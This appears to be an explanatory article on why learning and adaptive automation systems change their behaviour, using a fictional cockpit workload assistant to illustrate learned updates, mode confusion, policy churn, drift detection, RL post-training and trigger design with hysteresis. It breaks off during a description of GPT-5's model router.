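# When and why a learning system changes its decision logic, and how a person can find the triggers, thresholds and assumptions

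## What it means for a system's decision logic to change

An automated system's decision logic is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Engineers wrote this rule by hand for older autopilots. In a learning system, a training procedure fits the rule to data, and further training can change it after people have come to rely on it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, call the rule a policy. Someone who works with such a system usually sees only that it has behaved differently from last time. The rule may have changed, or something else may have changed while the rule stayed the same, and the user may not be able to tell which.

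Suppose a cockpit assistant can take over one of the pilot's tasks, such as holding altitude. A separate program uses the pilot's heart rate and control movements to compute a workload score between 0 and 100, and the assistant takes over when the score exceeds 60. On Monday the score reaches 65 and the assistant takes over. On Friday the score reaches 65 again, but the assistant does not take over.

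Systems like this fictional assistant exist. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on how people and AI systems work together in military operations, uses the term "adaptive automation" for systems that change their own level of automation according to time, the person's performance or state, or some other predefined characteristic. The report lists critical events, drops in human performance and physiological measures among the possible triggers. Some US Air Force fighters have such a system, which takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. In "adaptable automation", by contrast, the person sets the level and so at least knows that it has changed.

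The assistant's decision logic is "take over if the score exceeds 60". The trigger is the condition that causes the switch, here a score above the limit, and the threshold is the value at which the decision changes, here 60. A trigger can also start a round of relearning, as when a run of bad results prompts an update. An assumption is something that must be true for the rule to work as intended. Here, the score must track workload, a pilot with a score of 65 must be better off with help, and the pilot must notice the handover. The rule goes wrong when any assumption stops being true, even if nobody wrote it down.

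### Four explanations for Friday

Between Monday and Friday, a training run on the week's flights may have moved the assistant's threshold from 60 to 70, so 65 is no longer enough. This is a learned change, meaning that the rule itself is different and the same pilot in the same circumstances now gets a different action. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes the medical equivalent. A doctor enters a patient's findings into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters identical findings for a second patient, who is like the first in every relevant respect, and receives a different diagnosis.

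Or the rule may always have been to take over above 60 except during the approach to landing. Monday's 65 came during cruise and Friday's came during approach. In that case the system has not changed, and the pilot knew only half of the rule. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a 2007 incident, taken from a captain's own report, in which such a situational switch sent a Boeing 737 off course. Wake turbulence from another aircraft had knocked the autoflight system out of the mode that follows a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected them, by which time the deviation had reached about 70 degrees.

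Context build-up is a third candidate. Suppose the assistant stores the pilot's recent refusals, and a fixed rule raises the limit by five points for each one. The pilot refused two takeovers on Thursday, so the limit is 70 on Friday. The system's parameters, the numbers that training sets, are the same as on Monday, and clearing the stored refusals restores Monday's behaviour. People might still call this learning in everyday speech.

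Finally, the cause may lie outside the assistant. On Wednesday a technician installed a new version of the scoring program, which scores a pilot in the same state ten points lower. The cockpit display still uses the old calculation and shows 65, but the assistant receives 55 and, as its rule requires, leaves the task alone. Hatherley gives a similar example from hospitals, where new record-keeping software can format the same patient information differently, causing a diagnostic model that learned from the old format to misread it.

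The right response to Friday depends on which of these happened. If the threshold rose through learning, somebody has to judge whether 70 is a better limit than 60, and then either restore the earlier version or tell every pilot about the new one. If approach was always an exception, the system needs no repair, but the pilot needs to be told about that condition. If stored refusals were the cause, somebody has to decide how long a refusal should count, and people need a way to see and clear them. If the score was faulty, the scoring program needs work. Retraining the assistant on the new scores might remove Friday's symptom, but it would fit the threshold to a bad measurement.

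A wrong diagnosis can lead to a failed fix or a false expectation. An engineer who blames learning and reinstalls Monday's model will still see Friday's behaviour if the scoring program was at fault. A pilot who concludes that the limit has gone up, when the real reason was the approach, will be surprised in cruise the following week when the assistant takes the task at 61. There may also be more than one cause. If one software release contains both a retrained model and new sensor code, the single observation at 65 does little to show which one changed the behaviour.

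### What the pilot has to know

People predict a machine with a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves and why. The pilot's might be "it helps when I'm busy" or the exact rule with its exception. To act on the rule in flight, the pilot also needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies report takes from the researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. On Friday, perception is seeing that the score is 65 and the assistant is on standby. Comprehension is understanding that the approach exception is in force. Projection is expecting no help before touchdown and planning the next few minutes accordingly.

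The mental model is fairly stable and situation awareness changes by the minute, but what belongs to each can change. When the division of work between pilot and machine was fixed, a pilot could learn it once. The committee argues that when tasks shift between person and machine, the pilot also has to keep track of the current division during the flight.

Two properties of a system help with this, and writers often run them together. Transparency is how far a person can understand and predict the system while it is operating. Explainability is how well someone can obtain its reasons, usually after it has acted. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, draws the line in much the same place: explanations often look backward and stand apart from the system's outputs, whereas transparency is a matter of real time and belongs in the operator's interface. A line on Friday's display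 reading "standby, approach phase" would be transparency. A debriefing that traces the decision to the approach exception would be an explanation, and it would come too late for Friday's landing, though it might improve the mental model that the pilot brings to the next one. (The National Academies report uses "transparency" for both and calls the real-time part "display transparency". The narrower sense is more convenient here.)

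### Mode confusion

Pilots faced this problem decades before machine learning reached the cockpit. A mode is a setting in which automation follows a particular set of rules, and mode confusion is acting on a wrong belief about which mode the automation is in. The definition that Rosenkrans quotes also covers crews who do not fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes. Both could happen on Friday. The pilot may think the assistant is ready to step in when it is inhibited, or may see that it is on standby but not know what standby involves.

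As automation became more capable, it also became harder to supervise. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that a person supervising a flexible system with many modes must know more about it and also keep track of which mode it is in. By 2004, Boeing researchers had counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical transport aircraft. They also found that some pilots wrongly believed that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan.

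Mistaking which mode a system is in can be fatal. Investigators of a 1992 Airbus A320 accident in France concluded that the crew had unintentionally commanded an abnormally high rate of descent because they believed a different vertical mode was selected. In a small simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path, although the cockpit display had announced every change in the normal way. According to the Boeing researchers, 30 to 40 percent of mode-change indications go undetected, so a person can miss a change even when the system displays it correctly.

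Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that crews generally discover such a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. On their evidence, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak. The workload assistant meets the first condition by design, and whether it meets the other two depends on training and on the display.

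### Why learning makes the old problem harder

An autopilot's mode logic is complicated, but it stays the same until the next refit, so what an airline teaches its pilots about it, however imperfectly, remains true until then. If the autopilot learns, its logic can change and make a pilot's accurate mental model wrong within days. Endsley notes in her 2019 slides that learning systems may receive updates daily, weekly or monthly, and concludes, "Can't just train once and be done." In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she adds that users may not know the logic has changed, let alone be able to revise their mental models to match.

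An update that makes a system more accurate can still make the people using it perform worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or sound. Players could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or compute the true answer themselves for no reward. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so players who accepted every label would earn nothing on average, the same as if they computed every answer. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin mislabelled, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Teams did better if the remaining errors were confined to objects Marvin had mislabelled before, such as small blue squares. If the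 update introduced errors on other objects, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had never improved, because players had to learn again where it made mistakes.

The game is artificial on purpose. The true labels were random, so no player could develop any expertise of their own, and a pilot who can judge the situation independently may suffer less. But Bansal and colleagues also measured how far ordinary retraining preserves what users have learned to count on. Their compatibility score compares an old version $h_1$ with a new version $h_2$:

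$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Retraining a simple statistical model that predicts deaths in hospital improved its overall performance, but its compatibility score was 0.40, so the new version failed on 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. A small neural network on the same task scored 0.76. The old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, which is probably a bigger jump than in most updates to a system already in service. These figures therefore show that an update can introduce many new errors, but they are less reliable as an estimate of how many a typical update introduces.

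Users can't be relied on to notice a change either. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people saw, over 7,200 trials, whether an AI's answer had been correct and then stated how accurate they expected the AI to be. In 67.3 percent of trials, the stated belief did not change. Some of this may be stubbornness, but the paper cautions that people may also have rounded their answers or made adjustments too small to report. The experiment dealt with ordinary successes and errors rather than updates, so it bears on the pilot's case only indirectly. Still, if people often report no change of mind after direct feedback, they probably won't notice a shift in a threshold they can't see.

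Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Explaining a single decision doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the assistant offers a counterfactual explanation, which names a nearby situation in which it would have decided differently: "with a score of 71, takeover would have occurred". This describes Friday's rule but not Monday's, and the pilot wants to know why the assistant acted on Monday but not on Friday. Hatherley calls questions that compare two actual events bi-factual and notes that few explanation methods address them. He also doubts that answers would fully solve the problem, since they would only approximate the real difference between two versions and would give a busy person more to read.

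Hatherley responds to the objection that this holds machines to a double standard, since colleagues change their minds without notice and medical guidelines change too. He argues that a human expert can say why today's advice differs from last month's, that a minor update can drastically alter a model's output, and that one model may influence millions of decisions. The first argument is somewhat weaker now that conversational systems can also answer that question, although nothing guarantees that their answer describes what actually changed. His argument about scale seems stronger.

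### The National Academies' statement of the problem

The 2022 National Academies committee turned these worries into research objectives. Objective 5-4 starts from the premise that AI based on machine learning can change its "capabilities, logic, and strategies" in dynamic and perhaps unpredictable ways, and that both its reasoning and the effect of its training data can be opaque. The committee therefore asked what additional transparency such systems require and how designers could provide it. Objective 5-7 calls for ways to explain rapidly "how and when AI behavior and underlying reasoning has changed", perhaps using the person's prior understanding as the benchmark. The committee pointed out that conventional automation also needs such explanations, because suppliers can update it remotely with little notice to the operator.

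The committee stated these needs but offered no method for meeting them. Its wording also doesn't distinguish between the four causes. A change of "strategies" could be a learned change or a situational switch under a fixed rule, and a remote update could alter the model or only the software around it. A researcher trying to meet objective 5-7 for the workload assistant would have to separate these causes before they could convey anything correct.

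The committee also recorded a disagreement about when operators should be informed. Some researchers hold that learning systems make real-time displays more important, since the operator's mental model will often be out of date. Others think that people in demanding military operations have no attention to spare and must get the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The workload assistant partly supports both views, because a pilot can learn of a new threshold before take-off but needs a display to know whether the approach exception applies at a given moment.

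The suggestion about prior understanding may be the most practical part of objective 5-7. A new pilot needs only the message "takeover limit: 70". The pilot who flew on Monday also needs to know that the limit changed from 60 on Wednesday. Someone can write that only if they have kept Monday's version of the system, or at least a record of how it behaved, and Hatherley notes that developers often don't update a model's documentation when they update the model.

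## How learning alters a decision rule

If someone has kept Monday's version of the assistant, comparing it with the later version will show that the limit rose from 60 to 70, but not how. In most learning systems, a training program makes changes like this by repeating a small arithmetic step many times. The step compares what the system did with some signal of what it should have done, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a simple rule, anyone with a calculator can follow the arithmetic.

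### How two refusals move the threshold

The assistant's limit of 60 could come from a logistic rule, which converts the workload score $w$ into a probability that taking over is the right thing to do:

$$p(w)=\sigma(0.2w+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The assistant takes over whenever $p$ exceeds one half, which happens when $0.2w+b$ is greater than zero. With $b=-12$, the threshold is $w=-b/0.2=60$. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume training can change $b$ but not the slope of 0.2.

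At a score of 65, $0.2\times65-12=1$ and $p=0.731$. The assistant takes over and the pilot refuses. The training program records the refusal as $y=0$, meaning that the correct answer was to leave the task alone (a welcome takeover would be $y=1$). The usual error measure for such a rule is the log loss, and its rate of change with respect to $b$ works out as $p-y$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, multiplies that amount by a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the step size, and subtracts the result from $b$. With $\eta=1$:

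$$b_{\text{new}}=b-\eta\,(p-y)=-12-(0.731-0)=-12.731$$

The threshold is now $12.731/0.2$, or about 63.7. A score of 65 is still above it, so the assistant takes over at 65 again, and the pilot refuses again. This time $p$ is 0.567, which makes the step smaller, but the threshold still moves past 65.

| | $b$ | Probability at a score of 65 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any refusal | −12.00 | 0.73 | 60.0 |
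| After one refusal | −12.73 | 0.57 | 63.7 |
| After two refusals | −13.30 | 0.43 | 66.5 |

The pilot objected only to takeovers at 65. But $b$ enters the calculation for every score, so the assistant will now also not take over at 61 and 62, although the pilot never objected at those scores. If the same $b$ is used in every phase of flight, two refusals in cruise also change when the assistant takes over in a climb. Deleting the log of refusals would undo a change caused by context build-up, but it would not undo these changes, because they are stored in $b$.

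A learning rate of 1 is unrealistic. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses it to illustrate a policy with one parameter and calls it far too large for practical use. At a rate of 0.01, the first refusal would move the threshold by less than 0.04 points, and raising the threshold to 65 would take roughly 160 refusals at a score of 65. The pilot would see no difference at that score until the threshold reached 65, and then the takeovers would stop.

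The training method also affects how far the threshold moves. A reinforcement learner treats the refusal as a bad reward for the action it took, say −1, rather than as the right answer to a question, and lowers the probability of taking that action again in that situation. In the basic policy-gradient method that the textbook describes, the step is proportional to $1-p$ rather than $p$, so the first refusal moves the threshold only to 61.3. With this method, it takes four refused takeovers at 65, instead of two, for the threshold to pass that score. To work out the new threshold, a person therefore needs to know the training method as well as every refusal and the learning rate.

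### Small changes in value, large changes in action

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate each available action's value, which is the future reward it is expected to bring, and pick the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. Suppose the assistant's estimates are 1.00 for taking over and 0.98 for leaving the task alone. If an update lowers the first estimate by 0.03, the assistant switches from always taking over in that situation to never doing so. If the second estimate had been 0.50, the same update would not have changed its behaviour. The difference between the two highest values is called the action gap. When it is narrow, a complete reversal of behaviour may reflect almost no change in what the system has learned.

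A single update to a neural network can change the greedy action in many situations at once, because the same parameters produce the action values for all of them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in DQN, a well-known learner that estimates action values with a neural network, as it trained on Atari video games. The study compared the network with a copy of itself from one update earlier and counted the situations in which the greedy action had changed. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10 percent of situations. The average was about 9 percent for DoubleDQN, a variant that learns from only 32 stored moments of play per update, and about 6 percent for R2D2, a quite different system.

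At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average situation. Experts expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 percent of situations, the median answer was 1,000 updates.

Most of this change doesn't seem to improve the rule. In the game Pong, each update late in training still changed the greedy action in about 5 percent of situations, even though the agent's performance had stopped changing and was arguably optimal. Stable performance is therefore poor evidence that the rule has stopped changing.

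The researchers also tested possible causes of churn. It persisted when they held fixed the data the agent learned from, and when they held fixed the targets it learned towards. It fell sharply when they froze the deeper layers, leaving only a linear function to learn, and substantially under a training method that widens action gaps. These two reductions are consistent with churn arising from narrow action gaps combined with parameters that many situations share.

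Removing churn can hurt learning, because churn makes the agent try different actions. In many games, agents trained well without deliberate random moves, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed the churn. However, agents kept most of the benefit when they chose actions using a copy of the network that was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates, so much of the churn seems to serve no purpose.

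Later work has found cases where it does harm. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) compared PPO, a widely used algorithm, with a variant that waits for its value estimates to settle before it changes the policy it is aiming for. In a small test world made of rooms, the variant made 40 such changes in 195 rounds of training and found the best route. Ordinary PPO learned to avoid a room on that route, which the paper attributes to value estimates that generalised wrongly from one place to another. The result illustrates the mechanism, but a single toy environment can't show how often it matters.

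Churn happens during training, so a product with frozen parameters has none. Its users see only the differences between released versions. But if a company takes each week's release from a training run that is still going, some of the changes in decisions will probably reflect when someone saved the parameters. A pilot who asks what the assistant learned from last week's flights may be asking about a change that did not come from those flights.

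### Systems that relearn when an alarm fires

Other systems keep their rule fixed until a monitor detects concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes real drift, in which that relation changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. If a new cockpit layout makes a workload score of 65 easy to manage, the drift is real. If the airline schedules more night flights and high scores become more common, the drift is virtual, and the old threshold may still be right. Drift can be abrupt or smooth, alternate between old and new conditions for a while, or recur with the seasons.

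The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, is a standard monitor of this kind. It watches the error rate. For the workload assistant, an error could be a takeover that the pilot refuses or a request for help that the assistant failed to anticipate. After $i$ cases with an error rate of $p_i$, the method computes the standard deviation that chance alone would produce:

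$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point at which $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It then applies two limits:

$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}\qquad \text{drift: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts storing new cases. If the error rate then reaches the drift limit, the system trains a new model on the stored cases and replaces the old one. If the error rate falls back first, the system discards the stored cases.

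Suppose the lowest point came after 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10 percent. Then $s_{\min}$ is about 0.95 percentage points, and the limits are about 11.9 percent for a warning and 12.8 percent for drift. If the true error rate jumps to 30 percent, the warning comes after about 50 further cases on average and the drift signal after about 100. The method reacts more slowly after a longer stable period, because the running error rate averages over the whole history. After 10,000 cases at 10 percent, the same jump triggers relearning only after about 300 further cases.

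Unlike a system that learns after every refusal, the assistant may behave identically for months and then have a new threshold from one flight to the next. The pilot may get no warning, because the trigger is a statistic over hundreds of cases, many of them from other pilots' flights. A log of alarms would show when the change happened, but someone would still have to measure the new threshold.

The method also misses some changes. If pilots start to refuse more takeovers in cruise and fewer during climb, the overall error rate can stay at 10 percent even though the right rule has changed in both phases. Hinder and colleagues argue that this limitation is mathematical. Monitoring a model's errors can reveal only the kinds of drift that affect those errors, and those kinds depend heavily on the type of model.

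A model that relies on a shortcut can hide drift in the same way, because its error rate stays roughly the same as long as the shortcut works, whatever happens to the other features. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, fed simple classifiers a stream of 40,000 descriptions of coloured shapes, in which the rule for the correct label changed three times. They altered the labels so that colour and shape were often enough to predict them, which encouraged the models to ignore size. The detector they tested monitors changes in the model's explanations instead of its raw errors. It found almost none of the changes for two of the three types of classifier, and for the third it raised three alarms, one of them false.

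The detector caught several more changes in time when a person was asked to point out features that the model should not be using. This took at most 106 requests over the whole stream. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. When they made a detector more sensitive on a second dataset, of electricity prices, it produced many false alarms.

Lalletti and Teso assume for simplicity that the correct answer is available at once, but in practice it often isn't. If only a monthly debriefing determines whether a takeover was right, the detector will start counting new errors up to a month late. Some errors never reach it. When the assistant doesn't take over at a score of 58 and an overloaded pilot copes without asking for help, nobody records the error.

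ADWIN, another standard detector, compares a window of past data with current data. It can instead monitor only the inputs, which requires no correct answers. But it would then also react to the extra night flights, which may not require a change in the rule, and it would miss a change in what pilots want at the same scores.

### New strategies or reweighted old ones

In the examples so far, learning moves the point at which the assistant chooses between two known actions. A language model can change in far more ways, because it writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its strategy for a problem is a pattern across thousands of such choices. Companies first train a base model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when, for instance, its final answer to a maths problem is correct. Researchers disagree about whether this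 second stage gives the model new strategies or only makes it use some of its existing ones more often. If it only does the latter, a thorough list of what the old version did should cover the new one too.

The main tool in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their trained versions when $k$ is large, and concluded that training mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate on single attempts from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent.

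They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens, yet it recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent confidence interval 77.0 to 108.6). Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always does, recovered 35 percent. Imitating the trained model's habits by rule did not work. Forcing the word "Wait" at set points, to prompt a second look, cut the success rate to 4.5 percent. Repeated runs of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the main effect of 8.4 points is much larger than that variation.

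Other studies support the reweighting view. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning affects only 1 to 3 percent of token positions, and that the tokens it promotes were always among the base model's five most likely. The paper also matched or exceeded reinforcement learning's results with a far cheaper method that doesn't use it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolated 29 school-level maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to better formatting, but credits longer training with a modest gain in reasoning.

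The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial language with known rules for shortening strings of symbols and trained a small model from scratch on single steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol, on problems where the single-step route was often too long to fit in the space allowed. For the first 5,000 or so rounds, the model mostly got better at single steps. It then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, and by about round 12,500 it used such shortcuts more than single steps.

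On the two hardest sets of problems, the model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem before this training and succeeded within 16 attempts after it. Each set had only 16 problems, so even with zero solved out of 32, the old model could still be able to solve up to about 9 percent of such problems. The training results are averages over three runs. The researchers also tested the idea by having Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, again within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any of them in 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied one kind of shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required it.

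Results on models that use tools are weaker than they first appear. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, which the paper calls a genuine expansion of what the model can do. But if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22 percent of the time. On 100 maths problems that the training did not touch, the model gained three and lost three, which suggests how much the set of solved problems varies by chance. The paper estimates the noise in a related test of about 80 questions at around 4 points.

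Zhai and colleagues also describe the mechanism behind their expansion as reweighting, so some of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost any text. Whether a strategy counts as new then depends on how many attempts a researcher allows the base model, and on whether the researcher looks at single tokens or whole solutions. Suppose a solution turns on ten decisive tokens, and the base model gives each a 20 percent chance. Each token could be among the model's top five, as Akgül and colleagues found, yet the model would produce all ten together only about once in ten million attempts. Reinforcement learning could make that sequence routine by adjusting ten familiar choices. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly say that the base model supplies ingredients and training assembles them. Zhang and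 colleagues say that their results don't settle whether training creates paths that the base model lacked.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. This helps explain why the maths results look like reweighting, because a study that picks problems the base model can sometimes solve will mostly find existing solutions becoming more common. The language models in these studies are small, with at most 8 billion parameters where the papers give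 a size, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to leading commercial systems, which are trained for much longer.

For a person who uses the system, whether training added a new strategy or reweighted an existing one matters less than how likely the system is to use it. If the old version used a strategy once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who ran it 1,024 times on the same problem would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing that strategy. If the new version uses it half the time, the tester's list of known behaviour is badly out of date, even though training only reweighted an existing strategy.

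Reweighting can also remove strategies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training on one kind of task can suppress strategies that other tasks need, and that a model may solve a narrower range of problems even as its single-attempt success rate improves. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model had learned several ways to solve the same problems, but after reinforcement learning it used only the most accurate one.

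## How an unchanged system switches strategy

A system can also switch strategies while every parameter stays the same. The workload assistant switches whenever the score passes 60, and its approach exception makes it switch again before landing.

The condition that triggers such a switch is easiest to find when an engineer wrote it down, as in most adaptive automation. It is harder to find when a trained component chooses the strategy, and harder still when a language model changes strategy partway through a long conversation.

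### What triggers a switch in adaptive automation

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, draws on earlier human-factors research to list five kinds of trigger that work without a request from the operator: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physical state, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

An event trigger fires when something on a predefined list happens, such as an alarm that starts an emergency procedure. Anyone can check afterwards whether the event happened, but it is only a stand-in for the operator's workload. An engine warning may overwhelm one pilot and barely trouble another, yet the trigger fires for both. It does not fire in an emergency that nobody put on the list. An event can also reduce automation. O'Hara and Higgins describe a General Electric reactor design whose control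 system returns to manual operation after a major change such as an emergency shutdown, so an operator who expects more help in an emergency would get less.

A performance trigger compares the person's results with a limit, such as a deviation of more than 100 feet from the assigned altitude. It responds to actual trouble, but only after it has begun. It can also miss an overloaded pilot who holds altitude perfectly by ignoring the radio. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, note that researchers often treat performance as roughly the inverse of workload, which does not hold for this pilot.

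Physiological triggers, like the assistant's use of heart rate, may detect the overload before the errors start. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2003 assessment that found EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, the most promising measure. They also note that EEG signals were hard to read in noisy surroundings with early systems, and that engineers had to keep retuning the conversion from signal to mental state for each person. Sensors had improved by 2012, but the tuning problem matters when comparing two pilots. If the conversion suits one pilot better than the other, a score of 60 means a different workload for each, so the same written threshold is in practice a different rule for each pilot.

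A model-based trigger fires on a prediction. The system uses rules about the operator's resources, strategies and intentions to work out what the person is doing and will need next. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a helicopter system, rearranged the cockpit according to a model of active, planned and completed tasks. Such a system must usually guess the current task from the person's use of the controls, because asking would defeat the purpose. If it guesses wrong, it gives the wrong help, as in Feigh and colleagues' example of a pilot with a failed engine who receives routine weather updates instead of nearby landing sites.

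O'Hara and Higgins report the argument that combined triggers are more robust, since one signal can make up for another's errors. How far this holds depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose two independent signals each miss 10 percent of real overloads and fire wrongly in 10 percent of calm periods. If the assistant requires both, false takeovers fall to 1 percent but missed overloads rise to 19 percent. If either is enough, the two figures swap. Combined triggers also make the system harder to understand from outside. If a takeover needs both a score above 60 and a drift in altitude, a pilot who watches only the score will see the assistant act at 65 on some days and not on others.

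Feigh and colleagues add time, location and direct requests from the person to the list of triggers. A request is the easiest trigger to understand, but making one takes attention when the person has least to spare. They also point out that a complete design needs rules for how long a change should last and when it should end. Researchers had concentrated on what starts a change, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had contributed to accidents.

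### Two thresholds and the score in between

The workload assistant described so far has no rule for handing the task back. If it used the same limit in both directions, the assistant would have the task above 60 and the pilot would have it otherwise. O'Hara and Higgins explain that the automation would then switch each time the measurement crossed the limit, which could happen every few seconds because physiological measurements can rise and fall quickly.

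Suppose the assistant reads the score once a second, and the readings for a pilot with a steady workload scatter independently around 60 with a standard deviation of 5. About half the readings will fall on the opposite side of the limit from the one before, so the task will pass between the pilot and the assistant about 30 times a minute. Real readings a second apart would be more alike, which would slow the switching but not stop it.

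A perfect sensor wouldn't stop this repeated switching either, because a takeover changes what the sensor measures. If losing the task lowers the pilot's score from 65 to 50, the assistant immediately hands the task back, the score returns to 65, and the cycle starts again.

The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to switch on and a lower one to switch off. Household thermostats work this way. If the assistant takes over above 60 and hands back below 40, its rule for who has the task at time $t$, given the score $w_t$, is:

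$$m_t=\begin{cases}\text{assistant} & \text{if } w_t>60\\ \text{pilot} & \text{if } w_t<40\\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The last line means that whoever has the task keeps it while the reading is between 40 and 60. With the scattered readings above, the assistant would take over almost at once. It would then keep the task for about nine hours on average, because only a reading four standard deviations below the mean would return it. The drop from 65 to 50 also no longer starts a cycle.

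The same score can now go with either action:

| Time | Score | Who has the task |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 35 | Pilot |
| 10:05 | 50 | Pilot |
| 10:10 | 65 | Assistant |
| 10:15 | 50 | Assistant |
| 10:20 | 38 | Pilot |
| 10:25 | 50 | Pilot |

The score is 50 at both 10:05 and 10:15, but the assistant leaves the task alone the first time and holds it the second because the score went above 60 in between. Its decision logic has not changed. Someone who saw only those two readings and assumed a single threshold would naturally conclude that the threshold had fallen below 50, perhaps through learning. An observer can avoid this mistake by also recording who had the task just before each reading.

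Hysteresis falls between a situational switch and context build-up, because the system has to store one fact, which is who currently has the task. If the assistant always starts in standby and a technician restarts it at 10:15, the pilot gets the task back at a score of 50.

The drawback of the gap between the thresholds is that a pilot whose score settles at 45 after a busy spell never gets the task back, even though the assistant would not have taken it at 45. A designer can instead set a minimum time between changes, which O'Hara and Higgins raise as a way to keep operators from getting confused. What the assistant does then also depends on elapsed time. With a two-minute minimum, the assistant might still hold the task at a score of 30, and a pilot who knew only the two thresholds would think it had broken its own rule.

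### A switch that was itself trained

In other systems, a trained component chooses among several strategies or models, so there may be no written threshold to look up. A well-known example is the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them in real time. The router's inputs are the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the prompt. The description doesn't give weights or a cut-off for these inputs.

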